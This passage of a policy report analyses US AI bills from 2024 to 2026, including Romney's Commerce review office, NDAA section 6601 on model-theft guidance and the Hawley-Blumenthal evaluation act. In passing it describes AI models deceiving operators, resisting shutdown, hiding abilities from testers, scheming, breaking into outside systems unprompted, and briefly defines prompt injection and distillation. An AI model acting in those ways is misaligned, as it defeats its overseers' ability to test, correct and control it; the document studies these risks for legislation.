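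Senator Maggie Hassan's office also said the bill would ensure a "presumption of approval". Those words do not appear in the U.S. Senate text, but the bill would partly have had that effect. A developer would have needed no certificate, and a model could have gone on sale unless an official prohibited it. To prohibit a model, the under secretary would have had to notify the company within five days of finishing the review. This was a real retreat from the license in the April framework, under which a model would have stayed off the market if the office did nothing.

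The sponsors compared the review to the work of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which Burgan of MeriTalk explains brings several agencies together to examine the national security implications of foreign investments. The comparison fits the way the office would have drawn on other agencies and the fact that most transactions go ahead. It fits less well on who decides, because only the president can block a foreign investment, while the bill gave the power to block a model to an under secretary, subject to the Commerce Secretary.

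### Penalties

The bill would have imposed a prison sentence, of up to ten years, only on someone who knowingly released a model after the under secretary had prohibited it, not on a developer who skipped the evaluation or neglected its cybersecurity. News summaries tended not to make this distinction. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce*, for example, reported that developers who didn't comply would face criminal and civil penalties.

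Fines would have covered all other violations, including those by data center owners and cloud companies. They could have reached $1 million a day, even for offenders who did not know they were breaking the rules. The attorney general could also have asked a federal court to enforce the law. Unlike Blumenthal and Hawley's framework, the bill gave members of the public no right to sue. It also had no provision overriding state AI laws.

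Even without a license, these would have been very strong binding duties, because the office could have stopped a product before it harmed anyone and individual executives would have had a personal reason to obey.

### What the office could not require

The section on evaluations said the under secretary "may not require" evaluations to test for anything except CBRN or cyber risks. A similar limit applied to the red-teaming standards, and the power to prohibit a release covered only the same risks. Bias, fraud, disinformation, election interference and harm to children were therefore outside the office's powers, as was loss of human control unless it led to one of the listed dangers.

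The senators' April framework did not list loss of control among its risks, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had asked them to add it. The bill instead would have prevented the office from requiring tests for loss of control.

Under the bill, a model that deceived its operators and tried to avoid being shut down would have passed if it was no better than a search engine at helping someone make a weapon. The office could not have required the developer to test for deception, and if the developer had found and reported it anyway, the under secretary would have had no grounds to prohibit the release.

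A model that breaks into other organizations' computers without instructions is a harder case. The office could have argued that the model's outputs posed a cyber risk, since a break-in plainly is one. But the baseline measured what "a person" could do without the model, and the whole evaluation was designed around someone misusing a tool. Comparing people with and without a model measures how much the model helps a hacker, but provides little evidence about whether it will start hacking when nobody has asked it to.

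The review also didn't cover a company's internal use of its models, because it began only when the company wanted to release one. This is reasonable if the concern is misuse, since terrorists can't use an unreleased model unless they steal it, and the cybersecurity standards dealt with theft. Someone worried about loss of control would see it differently, because a model can act against its developer's wishes before it is released.

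The bill did leave one way to raise other dangers. The office would have studied unforeseen challenges and new risks from advanced AI and reported to Congress within three years of enactment, and every two years after that. If the bill had become law in January 2025, the first report could have come as late as January 2028. Congress would then have had to pass another law before the office could act on the findings.

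There is a decent case for the narrow scope. An office with a short list of dangers can hire the right specialists, and the government already has people who understand pathogens and nuclear material. Tests for weapons knowledge are also easier to design than tests for deception, where a capable model might behave well only because it is being tested. Companies also have reason to fear that an office with the power to stop a release will keep finding new reasons to do so. Moran said that the senators had listened to the technology industry, among others, and the narrow scope may have been a response to that fear. Although these arguments don't make loss of control less dangerous, they may explain why the senators left it out of a bill with prison terms.

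### Reactions

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that campaigned for rules against catastrophic AI risks, welcomed the bill the next day. In *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024), the group called it the first federal bill to provide robust oversight of frontier systems and argued that it would greatly improve security with little or no harm to innovation. The group's director, Jason Green-Lowe, liked the bill's combination of quick review and severe penalties.

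The claim that the bill would have placed almost no burden on companies is too generous. A company with a popular product might have lost nine months to reviews and appeals, and even a company whose model passed would have had to run the evaluation, secure its weights and send in reports. Supporters could still reasonably say that these burdens are small compared with a pandemic.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, described the bill as broader than it was. MacKenzie, in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, said it would guard against the "misuse and misalignment" of frontier models. But the office couldn't have required general tests for misalignment, which is when systems don't do what people intend. MacKenzie also cited polling in which 61% of Americans thought AI could threaten civilization. This doesn't show that people supported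 the bill or were mainly worried about weapons.

Groups that cared about AI safety in the broad sense endorsed a bill limited strictly to security risks, and at least one of them kept describing it in safety terms. They may have thought that an office for weapons risks would later take on others, or that any federal power to stop a dangerous release was worth having. The sponsors didn't lose these groups' support by focusing on security, but it is much less clear whether they gained support from anyone who would have opposed a broader bill. This is because the five sponsors were two Republicans, two Democrats and an independent, and nearly all of them had already worked on the April framework.

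There is little record of opposition to the bill, and FedScoop and Burgan quoted only its sponsors. The bill was introduced two weeks before the end of the Congress, when nobody had much reason to fight it, so the lack of recorded opposition does not show that the industry accepted it. In 2023, Nvidia's William Dally had objected to rules made by one country alone, and the same objection could be made to this bill. American companies would have waited for reviews, while a foreign developer could publish its model from abroad, beyond the practical reach of the attorney general.

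### Two weeks to live

The senators introduced the bill on 19 December 2024, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee the same day. Congress Docket's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), an unofficial tracker, lists no later action. FYI's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024), from the American Institute of Physics' science policy service, lists the introduction as the bill's only action. The bill therefore stayed at "introduced", the first label on the scale of progress. It expired on 3 January 2025, and AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) marks it as defunct.

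The bill's sponsors knew it would not pass. Romney had given his farewell speech earlier that month, and he presented the bill as a starting point for the next Congress and the incoming administration. The Center for AI Policy said the bill came too late and called it a blueprint for 2025.

By then, even bills that were much further along had little chance of passing. The consulting firm FGS Global, in its *AI Policy Newsletter* (2024), expected the Future of AI Innovation Act to lapse even though the committee had approved it in July. The firm also reported doubts about the Take It Down Act, a bill against nonconsensual sexual deepfakes, although the Senate had already passed it and congressional leaders had put it into a year-end spending deal.

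Romney could no longer attach the bill to the annual defense act either. On the day he introduced it, his office announced that Congress had passed the final version of that year's act, according to a list of his press releases at Utah Policy, a site on Utah politics. The act included other measures of his. Two of his cosponsors had been well placed to add the bill to it. Reed chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Senator Angus King, according to his office's *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan “Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024), chaired one of its subcommittees. Introducing a separate bill after the defense act had passed looks much more like a way to put finished legal text on record than a serious attempt to enact it.

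The bill expired when the Congress ended, before any committee had time to consider it and without a vote. Its failure is therefore almost no evidence of whether Congress would accept a security argument for binding duties.

### No second attempt

The next Congress was a better test of the bill, because the sponsors had two full years and a finished text. Romney had left the Senate, but his four cosponsors remained. *AI’ve Got a Plan* (2025), the Senate Commerce Committee's record of a hearing that September, lists one of them, Moran, among the Republican members of the committee, which had received the bill in the previous Congress. Republicans now held the majority.

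No senator appears to have reintroduced the bill. In November 2025, Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced a similar-sounding resolution affirming the importance of America's "dominance" in AI, but it was not a new version of Romney's bill. *Senators Coons, Cotton introduce resolution to affirm America’s artificial intelligence dominance* (2025), from Coons's office, presents the resolution as a statement about staying ahead of China.

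Republicans had won the presidency and the Senate in November 2024. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, reported that Ted Cruz of Texas would chair the Commerce Committee and that Donald Trump would probably repeal Biden's executive order on AI. Trump repealed it on his first day in office. Transformer also reported that some of Trump's advisers strongly opposed regulation while others, notably Elon Musk, worried about AI's risks.

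That division could have favored a narrow bill about weapons. A law would also have been harder to undo than an executive order, which gave supporters of the 10^26 reporting rule a new reason to want one. But Moran, the only Republican left among the sponsors, would have had to ask his party for a new regulator that could block American products, just as its president was removing rules. Romney's departure probably mattered too, because he had led the effort since April and few senators want to spend time on a former colleague's most demanding bill.

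In the second half of 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside systems, different sponsors revived the idea of a Commerce Department review office in the FRONTIER Act.

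## June–December 2025: the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act and the defense act

In 2025, other members of Congress took up one of the Romney bill's concerns, the theft of advanced models, but nobody revived its release reviews. The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act would only have directed the NSA to work out how to guard model weights, whereas Romney's bill would have made developers follow government standards for guarding them. A shortened version of the 2025 bill became law that December as section 6601 of the defense act for fiscal year 2026, and it places no duties on developers.

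### The AI Safety Institute changes its name

By mid-2025, "safety" had become a politically awkward word in Washington. On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the department's AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Britain had renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February.

The American office kept much of its old work. As before, CAISI was to test models by voluntary agreement with their developers, without any power to regulate them. The announcement listed cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons among the risks CAISI would study. These are similar to the risks Romney's group had identified in 2024.

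Lutnick also complained that national security had been used for too long to justify censorship and regulation. So a sponsor couldn't assume that the administration would favor a bill just because it was about security. Officials could make the same complaint if it regulated American companies.

Section 101 of the U.S. Senate's *Future of AI Innovation Act* (2024) deals with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, and section 101 of the Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* uses the institute's new name, CAISI.

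### The AI Security Playbook

Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, introduced H.R. 3919 on 11 June 2025, eight days after Lutnick's announcement. His cosponsors were John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, and two Democrats, Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois. The bill (text in AGORA's *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act*, 2025) would have directed the NSA's AI Security Center to write an "AI Security Playbook" on protecting advanced AI from theft. Congress had given the center a basis in law six months earlier, through section 6504 of the previous year's intelligence act.

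The bill covered any AI that the NSA's director judged would gravely threaten national security if stolen, with no compute threshold. Its examples were systems that match or exceed human experts in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear matters, cyberattack, persuasion, research, autonomy or self-improvement. This definition wouldn't go out of date, but developers couldn't work out in advance whether it applied to their systems. That mattered much less because the bill required nothing of them.

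H.R. 3919 mentioned autonomy and self-improvement only as abilities that a foreign government might steal, although these are the abilities that people worried about loss of control talk about most. The bill had no findings section, and its title, scope and sponsors' statements all show that it was a security bill.

The Playbook would have covered:

- weak points at AI data centers and developers, especially those that ordinary computer systems don't share;
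- the components and information that would help a thief build similar AI, such as models and insights into how to train them;
- ways to detect, prevent and respond to cyberattacks;
- the levels of security, if any, that would need substantial government involvement in developing or overseeing advanced AI;
- how that involvement would work, including a hypothetical project to build such AI in a highly secure government environment.

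The plan for a government project was much more ambitious than the rest of the Playbook. A company can buy better locks and monitor its networks, but it can't run a counterintelligence service or give its engineers security clearances. If the NSA had concluded that only the government could protect a model from Chinese spies, the Playbook would have described how it might do so.

The reference to "levels of security" recalls RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which set out five levels, the highest meant to withstand the most capable states. The bill didn't name RAND, but it directed the NSA to work with a federally funded research center that had studied how to protect models from states. RAND runs several such centers.

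The sponsors made clear that they were asking only for a study. They included a clause under which nothing in the passage on security levels authorized or required the government to regulate anyone.

The director would have had to review companies' documents on security, interview experts, hold roundtables and visit places where companies develop AI. But the companies would not have had to answer questions or let anyone in. The NSA would have had to send the two congressional intelligence committees a progress report within 90 days and a final report within 270 days, with a public version.

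### Theft by asking questions

The sponsors' main example of theft was distillation, in which a developer puts many questions to one model and trains another on the answers. The developer does not need to break into a computer or obtain the first model's weights. The Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation* (2025) said there was evidence that DeepSeek had used illegal distillation to take insights from American models.

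In January 2025, OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of distilling its models without permission. Doing so can violate the model owner's terms of service, but it is much less clear that it breaks the law.

Protecting a model against distillation is also quite different from protecting it against spies. A company can keep the model's weights on isolated computers, but it has to give customers the model's answers to stay in business, so it must look for accounts whose questions are suspicious in number or kind. H.R. 3919 accounted for this by including the "exploitation of public interfaces" in its definition of theft.

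### Sponsors on the right committees

The sponsors were well placed to get the bill added to a larger one. According to Gottheimer's office, LaHood chaired the House Intelligence subcommittee that oversees the NSA, and Gottheimer was its senior Democrat. Moolenaar chaired the House's select committee on China, and Krishnamoorthi was its senior Democrat.

The House sent the bill to the Intelligence Committee alone (U.S. House of Representatives, *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act*, 2025). This suited the sponsors, LaHood and Gottheimer, because their committee writes the House's intelligence authorization act every year and could add a few pages to it, which would save them from having to find floor time for a separate bill.

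The China committee could not help in the same way, because it investigates and makes recommendations but cannot send bills to the floor. But its two leaders, one from each party, had now signed on to the bill and could present it as part of the competition with China. LaHood said that the Chinese Communist Party was aggressively targeting American AI, and Moolenaar said that the United States had to win the AI race.

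In the Senate, too, both sponsors of the companion bill, Indiana Republican Todd Young and Arizona Democrat Mark Kelly, sat on the Intelligence Committee. Young had also sponsored the Future of AI Innovation Act, but the Commerce Committee, which approved it, had no annual must-pass bill to put it in. Neither bill imposed binding duties, and only the one before the Intelligence Committee became law, in part. That bill was also smaller and had a stronger security argument, so it is hard to say how much Young's committee seat mattered.

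Young and Kelly introduced their bill on 19 November, and President Trump signed the defense act 29 days later. FYI's *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025) lists the introduction as the bill's only action. That is too little time for a new bill to win over Congress, which suggests that the members who negotiated the defense act's final text were already willing to include something like it.

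### Two intelligence bills

Rick Crawford, the Arkansas Republican who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, introduced its annual bill, H.R. 5167, on 8 September, and the committee approved it by voice vote two days later (CongressDocket, 2025). Section 411 of the committee's version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), contained nearly all of H.R. 3919.

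The committee made three substantive changes. It doubled the time for the progress report to 180 days and gave the NSA a year for the final report. It told the NSA to consult other agencies as appropriate, including CAISI and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. It also removed contingency and emergency plans from the description of the hypothetical government project, but kept the project and the clause disclaiming any regulation.

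Some neighboring sections aimed to speed up the government's use of AI. One was meant to maximize the classified data available for training models, and another to get AI tools approved faster for intelligence agencies. Members who wanted faster adoption had no reason to object to the Playbook, because it would not have slowed anyone down.

The Senate Intelligence Committee had already written its own bill, S. 2342, and approved it 15–2, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Panel OKs FY 2026 Intelligence Authorization Bill*. Section 607 directed the NSA's center to set up a research test bed where the agency, frontier AI companies and researchers could work together on AI security, according to the committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). The bill had no section on guidance against theft.

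AGORA's *Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center*, an earlier proposal to create the center, listed a subsidized test bed for companies and academics first among the center's functions.

Young and Kelly's Senate bill, the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025*, was milder than the House version. It replaced the Playbook with "guidance" and left out the question of government involvement and the hypothetical government project. But its guidance was to cover more: sabotage as well as theft, and the whole AI supply chain, including training data and computing systems. The bill still required talks with developers, reports to Congress and a public version of the guidance.

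The Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation* presented the bill as part of his wider roadmap for safe, transparent and accountable AI. But he and Young discussed the bill almost entirely in terms of foreign adversaries and attacks.

### What became law

Neither chamber passed its intelligence bill separately. The two committees negotiated a common text, and Congress put it into the defense act. There was also an attempt to use that act to override state AI laws. The House passed the defense act on 10 December by 312 votes to 112, and the Senate passed it on 17 December by 77 to 20. Trump signed it the next day. Neither chamber voted separately on section 6601.

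The section is much shorter than any of the earlier versions. The following comparison uses the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025):

| | H.R. 3919 (June) | House section 411 | Young–Kelly bill (November) | Section 6601 (December) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Playbook | Playbook | Guidance | Guidance |
| Threats | Theft | Theft | Theft and sabotage | Theft and sabotage |
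| Attackers | States and other well-resourced groups | The same | The same | States only |
| Plan for a secure government project | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Talks with developers | Required | Required | Required | Optional |
| Reports to Congress | 90 and 270 days | 180 days and one year | 180 and 365 days | None |
| Public version | Required | Required | Required | Not required |

The defense act kept the core of the House bill. The NSA must identify weaknesses unique to advanced AI, the parts of the technology that would help an adversary catch up, and strategies for defending against attacks. It must also publish the result.

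Although the text says "publish", the director may share the guidance at a classified or an unclassified level, with whichever agencies, researchers and companies seem appropriate. A start-up whose staff have no security clearances might be unable to read it. The director may also update it "from time to time", so the NSA could write the guidance once and never revise it, although methods of attack change quickly.

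Section 6601 does not define covered AI, so it no longer mentions autonomy or self-improvement. It also drops the wording that pointed to distillation and every explicit reference to model weights. Because "technology theft" is left undefined, it is unclear whether the guidance must address distillation. The NSA can read the section that way, and it would be odd not to, given the concern about DeepSeek.

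Under the narrower list of attackers, the NSA also no longer has to consider those that are not states. A criminal gang with enough money can steal a model and sell it to a foreign government. Most of the same defenses would stop both the gang and the government, so the change may have little practical effect.

The change to voluntary collaboration mostly affected the NSA's own work. Every earlier version would have required the agency to talk to developers and visit their facilities. Under section 6601, it "may collaborate, on a voluntary basis", with companies, researchers and other agencies. No version placed obligations on the companies, so an AI developer can ignore the guidance without breaking section 6601.

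### Whose text it is

The wording of section 6601 suggests that it came mainly from the House bill and its Senate companion. Its three main tasks follow the first three items of the Playbook in the same order. Its phrase "progress made by nation-state adversaries" also resembles H.R. 3919's reference to components that would contribute to "progress made by the actor".

Section 6601 also covers sabotage, the supply chain and attacks on the "confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of AI systems, all of which the Young–Kelly bill had added. It requires strategies to identify, protect, detect, respond and recover, the same five verbs as in the Young–Kelly bill. The House bill had only "detect, prevent, and respond".

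These matches may mean that the negotiators copied from Young and Kelly, but the senators' staff may instead have borrowed from a draft already in negotiation. The two senators introduced their bill less than three weeks before the final text of the defense act appeared on 7 December. Either way, the House had proposed guidance against model theft five months before the senators introduced their companion bill, and the Senate committee's bill contained nothing like it.

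Much less of the Senate committee's section 607 made it into the law. The committee wanted the NSA to build a test bed. Section 6601 only permits the agency to give its partners computing resources for work on "model safety and security", which sounds like a small piece of that test bed. Section 6601 also adds to the center's existing list of functions, as the title of section 607, "Additional functions and requirements of Artificial Intelligence Security Center", suggests the committee's version would have done.

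Section 6601 of the defense act is mostly a cut-down version of H.R. 3919, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, with additions from the Young–Kelly bill and perhaps part of the Senate committee's idea. On the scale of progress, H.R. 3919 counts as partly enacted, inside another law. A month after Trump signed the defense act, AGORA still listed H.R. 3919 as only proposed, which was correct for the bill itself but misleading because parts of it had become law.

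AGORA's page on section 6601 dates the proposal to 14 March 2025, three months before H.R. 3919. That is the date of S. 1071, which began as a bill to remove one man's remains from a national cemetery in Texas. Congress later replaced the bill's text with the defense act.

Section 6601 uses the word "safety", which appears in neither H.R. 3919 nor the Young–Kelly bill. Negotiators added it to a clause about the NSA, so they probably did not consider it unacceptable after the renaming in June. It may have been easier to accept there because the work it described was optional for the agency.

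### Why the stronger parts disappeared

The negotiators did not explain their cuts. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* does not mention section 6601. A classified annex describes the committees' intentions in more detail, however, and could contain instructions for the NSA.

The explanatory statement makes it less likely that the negotiators dropped the Playbook's reports just to keep the law short. Negotiators can request reports in the statement instead, and they did so for several other subjects. For example, the Senate bill had required a report on secure mobile phones for intelligence agencies and an assessment of spying against NASA, and the statement directs the agencies to produce both within 90 days. It contains no similar request about AI theft, although one could have kept a deadline for the NSA.

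It is easier to see why the plan for a government AI project was cut. Even a hypothetical plan could have alarmed companies that feared a government takeover, and it fitted badly with the administration's desire for less government involvement in AI. Young and Kelly had already left it out of their bill. This explanation is a guess about motives, but it fits the pattern of cuts, which kept the sections on how companies could protect themselves and removed those that raised the possibility that they might not be able to.

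The security framing therefore helped less than enactment alone suggests. All the versions had the same security argument, friendly committees and the same defense act as a vehicle. This was enough to get advice to companies into law, but not to set a deadline for the agency writing that advice.

### Advanced AI at the Pentagon

The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) places the intelligence committees' work in Division F, where section 6601 comes just before a ban on DeepSeek in intelligence systems. The act's other main provisions on advanced AI are in Title XV, which the Congressional Research Service describes as covering cyber matters, with one of its five subtitles on AI. These provisions concern the Defense Department and the companies that sell to it.

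Section 1512 requires a department-wide policy on the security of AI systems, including against attacks that ordinary cybersecurity rules may miss. One is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page and a model that reads it may follow them. Others are tampering with a model and extracting it through repeated questions, which resembles the distillation that worried the House sponsors.

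Section 1513 calls for a framework of physical and cybersecurity requirements for how the department's suppliers protect the AI it buys, including source code and model weights. The framework has to address dishonest employees, weaknesses in the supply chain, and theft or tampering by adversaries, with stricter protection where the risk to national security is greater. The department can then write the requirements into contracts.

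This gives section 1513 much more force than section 6601. A frontier developer can ignore the NSA's guidance, but it may have to show that it protects its weights if it wants to sell to the Pentagon. The guidance could become part of those contracts, because the department would have little reason to write its own. But developers that don't sell to the Pentagon wouldn't face this requirement, even though their models may be just as valuable to a thief.

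Section 1535, the most unusual of the three, creates an AI Futures Steering Committee to prepare for AI more advanced than any that exists. The committee, led by the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must study technologies that could lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. It must also assess adversaries' progress toward such AI and propose a policy for how the department should evaluate, adopt and govern it and reduce its risks.

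Congress told senior defense officials to plan for general AI two years after Nvidia's William Dally dismissed uncontrollable general AI as science fiction. The section is in large part meant to keep China from getting such systems first, and it doesn't say that they will escape control. But the word "risks" is broad enough for the committee to consider loss of control, which section 6601 leaves out.

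The committee also has no authority over the companies that might build such a system. It only advises one department about that department's own use of AI. If a developer trained a dangerous model and never offered it to the military, the committee could do little more than mention it in a report.

### Deadlines and follow-through

If Congress had kept the timetable in H.R. 3919, the NSA's final report on the Playbook would have been due on 14 September 2026. The House committee's version would have made it due on 18 December. Section 6601 sets no deadline.

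Before the law passed, the NSA's center and allied agencies had issued advice on *Deploying AI Systems Securely* in April 2024 and *AI Data Security* in May 2025. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* recommended protecting model weights, but it was written mainly for organizations that use AI made by others. Section 6601 was supposed to meet the more demanding needs of frontier developers that expect attacks by foreign intelligence services.

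The Pentagon's provisions do have dates:

| Section | What the department had to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1535 | Set up the AI Futures Steering Committee | 1 April 2026 |
| 1512 | Adopt the AI security policy | 16 June 2026 |
| 1513 | Update Congress on the supplier framework | 16 June 2026 |
| 1512 | Report to Congress on AI security | 31 August 2026 |
| 1535 | Report to Congress on advanced AI | 31 January 2027 |

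These reports go to congressional committees, and the department does not have to release them, so a report may have been delivered on time even if it hasn't appeared in public. The steering committee ends on 31 December 2027, eleven months after its report is due.

The Pentagon published an AI strategy in January 2026, less than a month after Trump signed the act. Kraus describes the strategy as giving more weight to the risk of moving too slowly than to the risk of imperfectly aligned systems. It came out before the deadline for creating the steering committee, and it suggests that the department's leaders were more willing to adopt advanced AI quickly than to spend a year studying its dangers.

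A deadline in law does not guarantee that agencies will act. The intelligence act for fiscal year 2025 ordered the government to create a working group on the lessons of the war in Ukraine. A year later, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee, the group did not exist and agencies had not responded to repeated questions about it. The committees gave the agencies another 30 days.

That shows how little Congress can do when an agency ignores it, but the committees could at least point to an order the agencies had disobeyed. They will have a much weaker complaint if the NSA takes years over its guidance on AI theft. They can try to add a deadline in a later intelligence act. The next opportunity came quickly, in August 2026, with the bill covered by the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

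## July–December 2025: mandatory testing and the fight over state AI laws

In September 2025, while the intelligence committees were working on voluntary guidance for AI developers, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to make testing mandatory. The Senate had rejected a freeze on state AI laws three months earlier, but Republican leaders tried again to override those laws before the end of the year. Critics of federal testing and critics of state regulation made the same security argument, that domestic rules would help China.

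### What developers would have had to do

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), S.2938, would have covered any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. The system did not have to be general-purpose or suited to dangerous work, so a weather model trained with that many operations would have counted. The Energy Secretary could have proposed a new definition, but it would have taken effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it, which is about as hard as passing a bill.

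Within 90 days of enactment, the Energy Department would have set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Every developer of a covered system would have had to take part and, on request, hand over the materials the program needed. These could have included:

- the system's code;
- the data used to train it;
- the model weights;
- the software that runs it;
- details of its design and training.

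A developer that didn't comply could not have released its system to anyone outside the company. The fine for breaking either rule was at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit, whereas Romney's bill had set $1 million a day as the maximum. This bill had no prison terms, but a judge could not have reduced the fine below the minimum. That might have affected university laboratories, because the bill's definition of a developer included anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered system.

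The department's testers would have tried to jailbreak each model, or trick it into ignoring its safeguards, using methods at least as good as those they expected attackers to use. Some of the testing would have been classified, and outside assessors would have taken part where feasible. Each developer would then have received a report on the risks. These tests would have been more demanding than the ones companies run on their own models, because government testers would have had much less reason to want a reassuring result.

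The Secretary would also have had to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days. If the department took the full 90 days to set up the program, it would have had 270 days of testing on which to base the plan. The plan would have covered licensing, certification, the monitoring of computing hardware and perhaps a new agency. The Secretary would have updated it every year.

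The bill separately required proposals for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, which it defined as AI that can work on its own for long periods, matches or exceeds people at most tasks, and might change itself to escape human control. The proposals could include "potential nationalization". That December, negotiators removed even the mention of a hypothetical government AI project from the guidance on model theft.

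The program would have ended after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and the bill didn't specify whether the duty to participate would end too. The bill also set no start date for the ban on deployment, so the ban could have applied for up to 90 days before the program existed.

### A test without a pass mark

The bill gave the Energy Department no power to block a model because of its test results. A developer that had handed over its weights could have legally released the model the day after receiving a report that it would help terrorists build a weapon.

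Press accounts often described the bill as stricter than it was. Nextgov reported that a model would have to meet the bill's safety criteria, but the text has none. The libertarian magazine Reason wrote in *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI With New Legal and Regulatory* (2025) that developers would submit models for "testing and approval". Another Reason article claimed that the department could nationalize the technology if it judged the dangers likely enough, but the department could only have proposed nationalization to Congress as an option.

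Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", as Reason reported. That overstates the department's formal power, but the bill could have worked as a veto point in practice. It didn't define "participate" or set a deadline for finishing the tests, and it would have given the Secretary wide discretion over which materials were necessary, so a Secretary who wanted to delay a model could have kept asking for more.

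Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) reached a similar conclusion. It said the bill granted no regulatory authority, but that compulsory disclosure backed by fines made it a regulatory scheme in effect, and one certain to grow into active regulation. The sponsors probably would not have disputed that prediction, since they wanted the program to supply evidence for permanent oversight.

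### Which dangers each kind of test would catch

The program would have collected data on "adverse AI incidents". The bill listed loss of control, weaponization by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, "scheming" (deceiving the people in charge), and a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets. It also counted attempts to cause any of these.

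Only weaponization and infrastructure fit the security framing closely. The bill's opening statement listed national security first, followed by public safety, competitiveness, civil liberties and labor markets. In the announcement from Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), Hawley named national security, civil liberties and labor protections, and Blumenthal named infrastructure, labor markets and civil liberties. The bill's title, which refers to "risk evaluation", favors neither framing. The bill therefore counts as mixed.

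A test limited to CBRN and cyber risks, like the one in Romney's bill, would have given quite different results:

| Example | S.2938 | CBRN and cyber test |
|---|---|---|
| A terrorist group uses a model to design a pathogen | Covered | Covered |
| A loner with no ties to any adversary does the same | Unclear | Covered |
| An AI agent breaks into outside computers without instructions | Covered | Doubtful |
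| A model hides its abilities from its testers | Covered | Not covered |
| Companies use a model to replace many workers | Covered, but hard to test | Not covered |

Although the bill was broader overall, it defined weaponization by who was responsible: a foreign adversary, a foreign terrorist organization or "another adversary of the United States Government". That definition might not cover someone who wanted to poison his neighbors. A test of what a model enables any person to do avoids this problem.

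The bill's definition of loss of control, by contrast, was too broad. It included any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", so a chatbot that answered in English after its designers had told it to use French would technically have counted. Testers could have ignored such trivial cases, but if they had counted them, Congress would have learned little about danger from the total.

Jailbreaking a model before release cannot show how many people employers will replace with it. To assess job losses, the department would have needed economists and data from after the model's release. Effects on civil liberties are also hard to assess before release, since much depends on who uses the model and for what.

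Romney's office would have looked for fewer dangers than the Hawley–Blumenthal program, but it could have acted on what it found.

### Supporters and objectors

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill covered loss of control, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had wanted the Romney group to address. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), an article on MIRI's technical governance site, praised the bill for taking superintelligence seriously and for requiring disclosure before release. The article also called for disclosure before training and before a company used a model internally, arguing that a superintelligent system could be dangerous before anyone sold it.

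The bill may have partly achieved this. Its definition of a developer included a person "taking steps to initiate a training run", so the department could perhaps have requested information that early. But developers didn't have to announce training runs, and the department couldn't ask about one it didn't know of.

Americans for Responsible Innovation also supported the bill. MacKenzie, in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, summarized it as testing for weaponization and loss of control, a summary that left out civil liberties and jobs. The group's president, Brad Carson, quoted in FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*, argued that if Silicon Valley was right that AI might surpass human intelligence, Congress had to take oversight seriously. His argument is a decent reply to companies that advertise such systems while opposing rules for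 them, but it doesn't show that this program would have made the systems safer.

Direct evidence that industry opposed S 2938 is limited. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) said industry opposition might stop the bill, but FedScoop, Nextgov and Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* covered its introduction without quoting any AI company or a White House response to it. Axios reported a general White House warning that regulation could hamper innovation and competition with China, and FedScoop contrasted the bill with the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan, which prioritized removing barriers to AI development.

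Companies had at least two good reasons to object. The bill provided no new money, so they might have waited a long time for an understaffed program to test their models. They would also have had to hand over weights and training data to the Energy Department, and the bill set no rules for storing them. Foreign spies would have had a strong interest in a collection of America's best models. The department has long guarded nuclear secrets, but a bill partly about foreign adversaries should have included rules to protect the models from theft.

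### In committee

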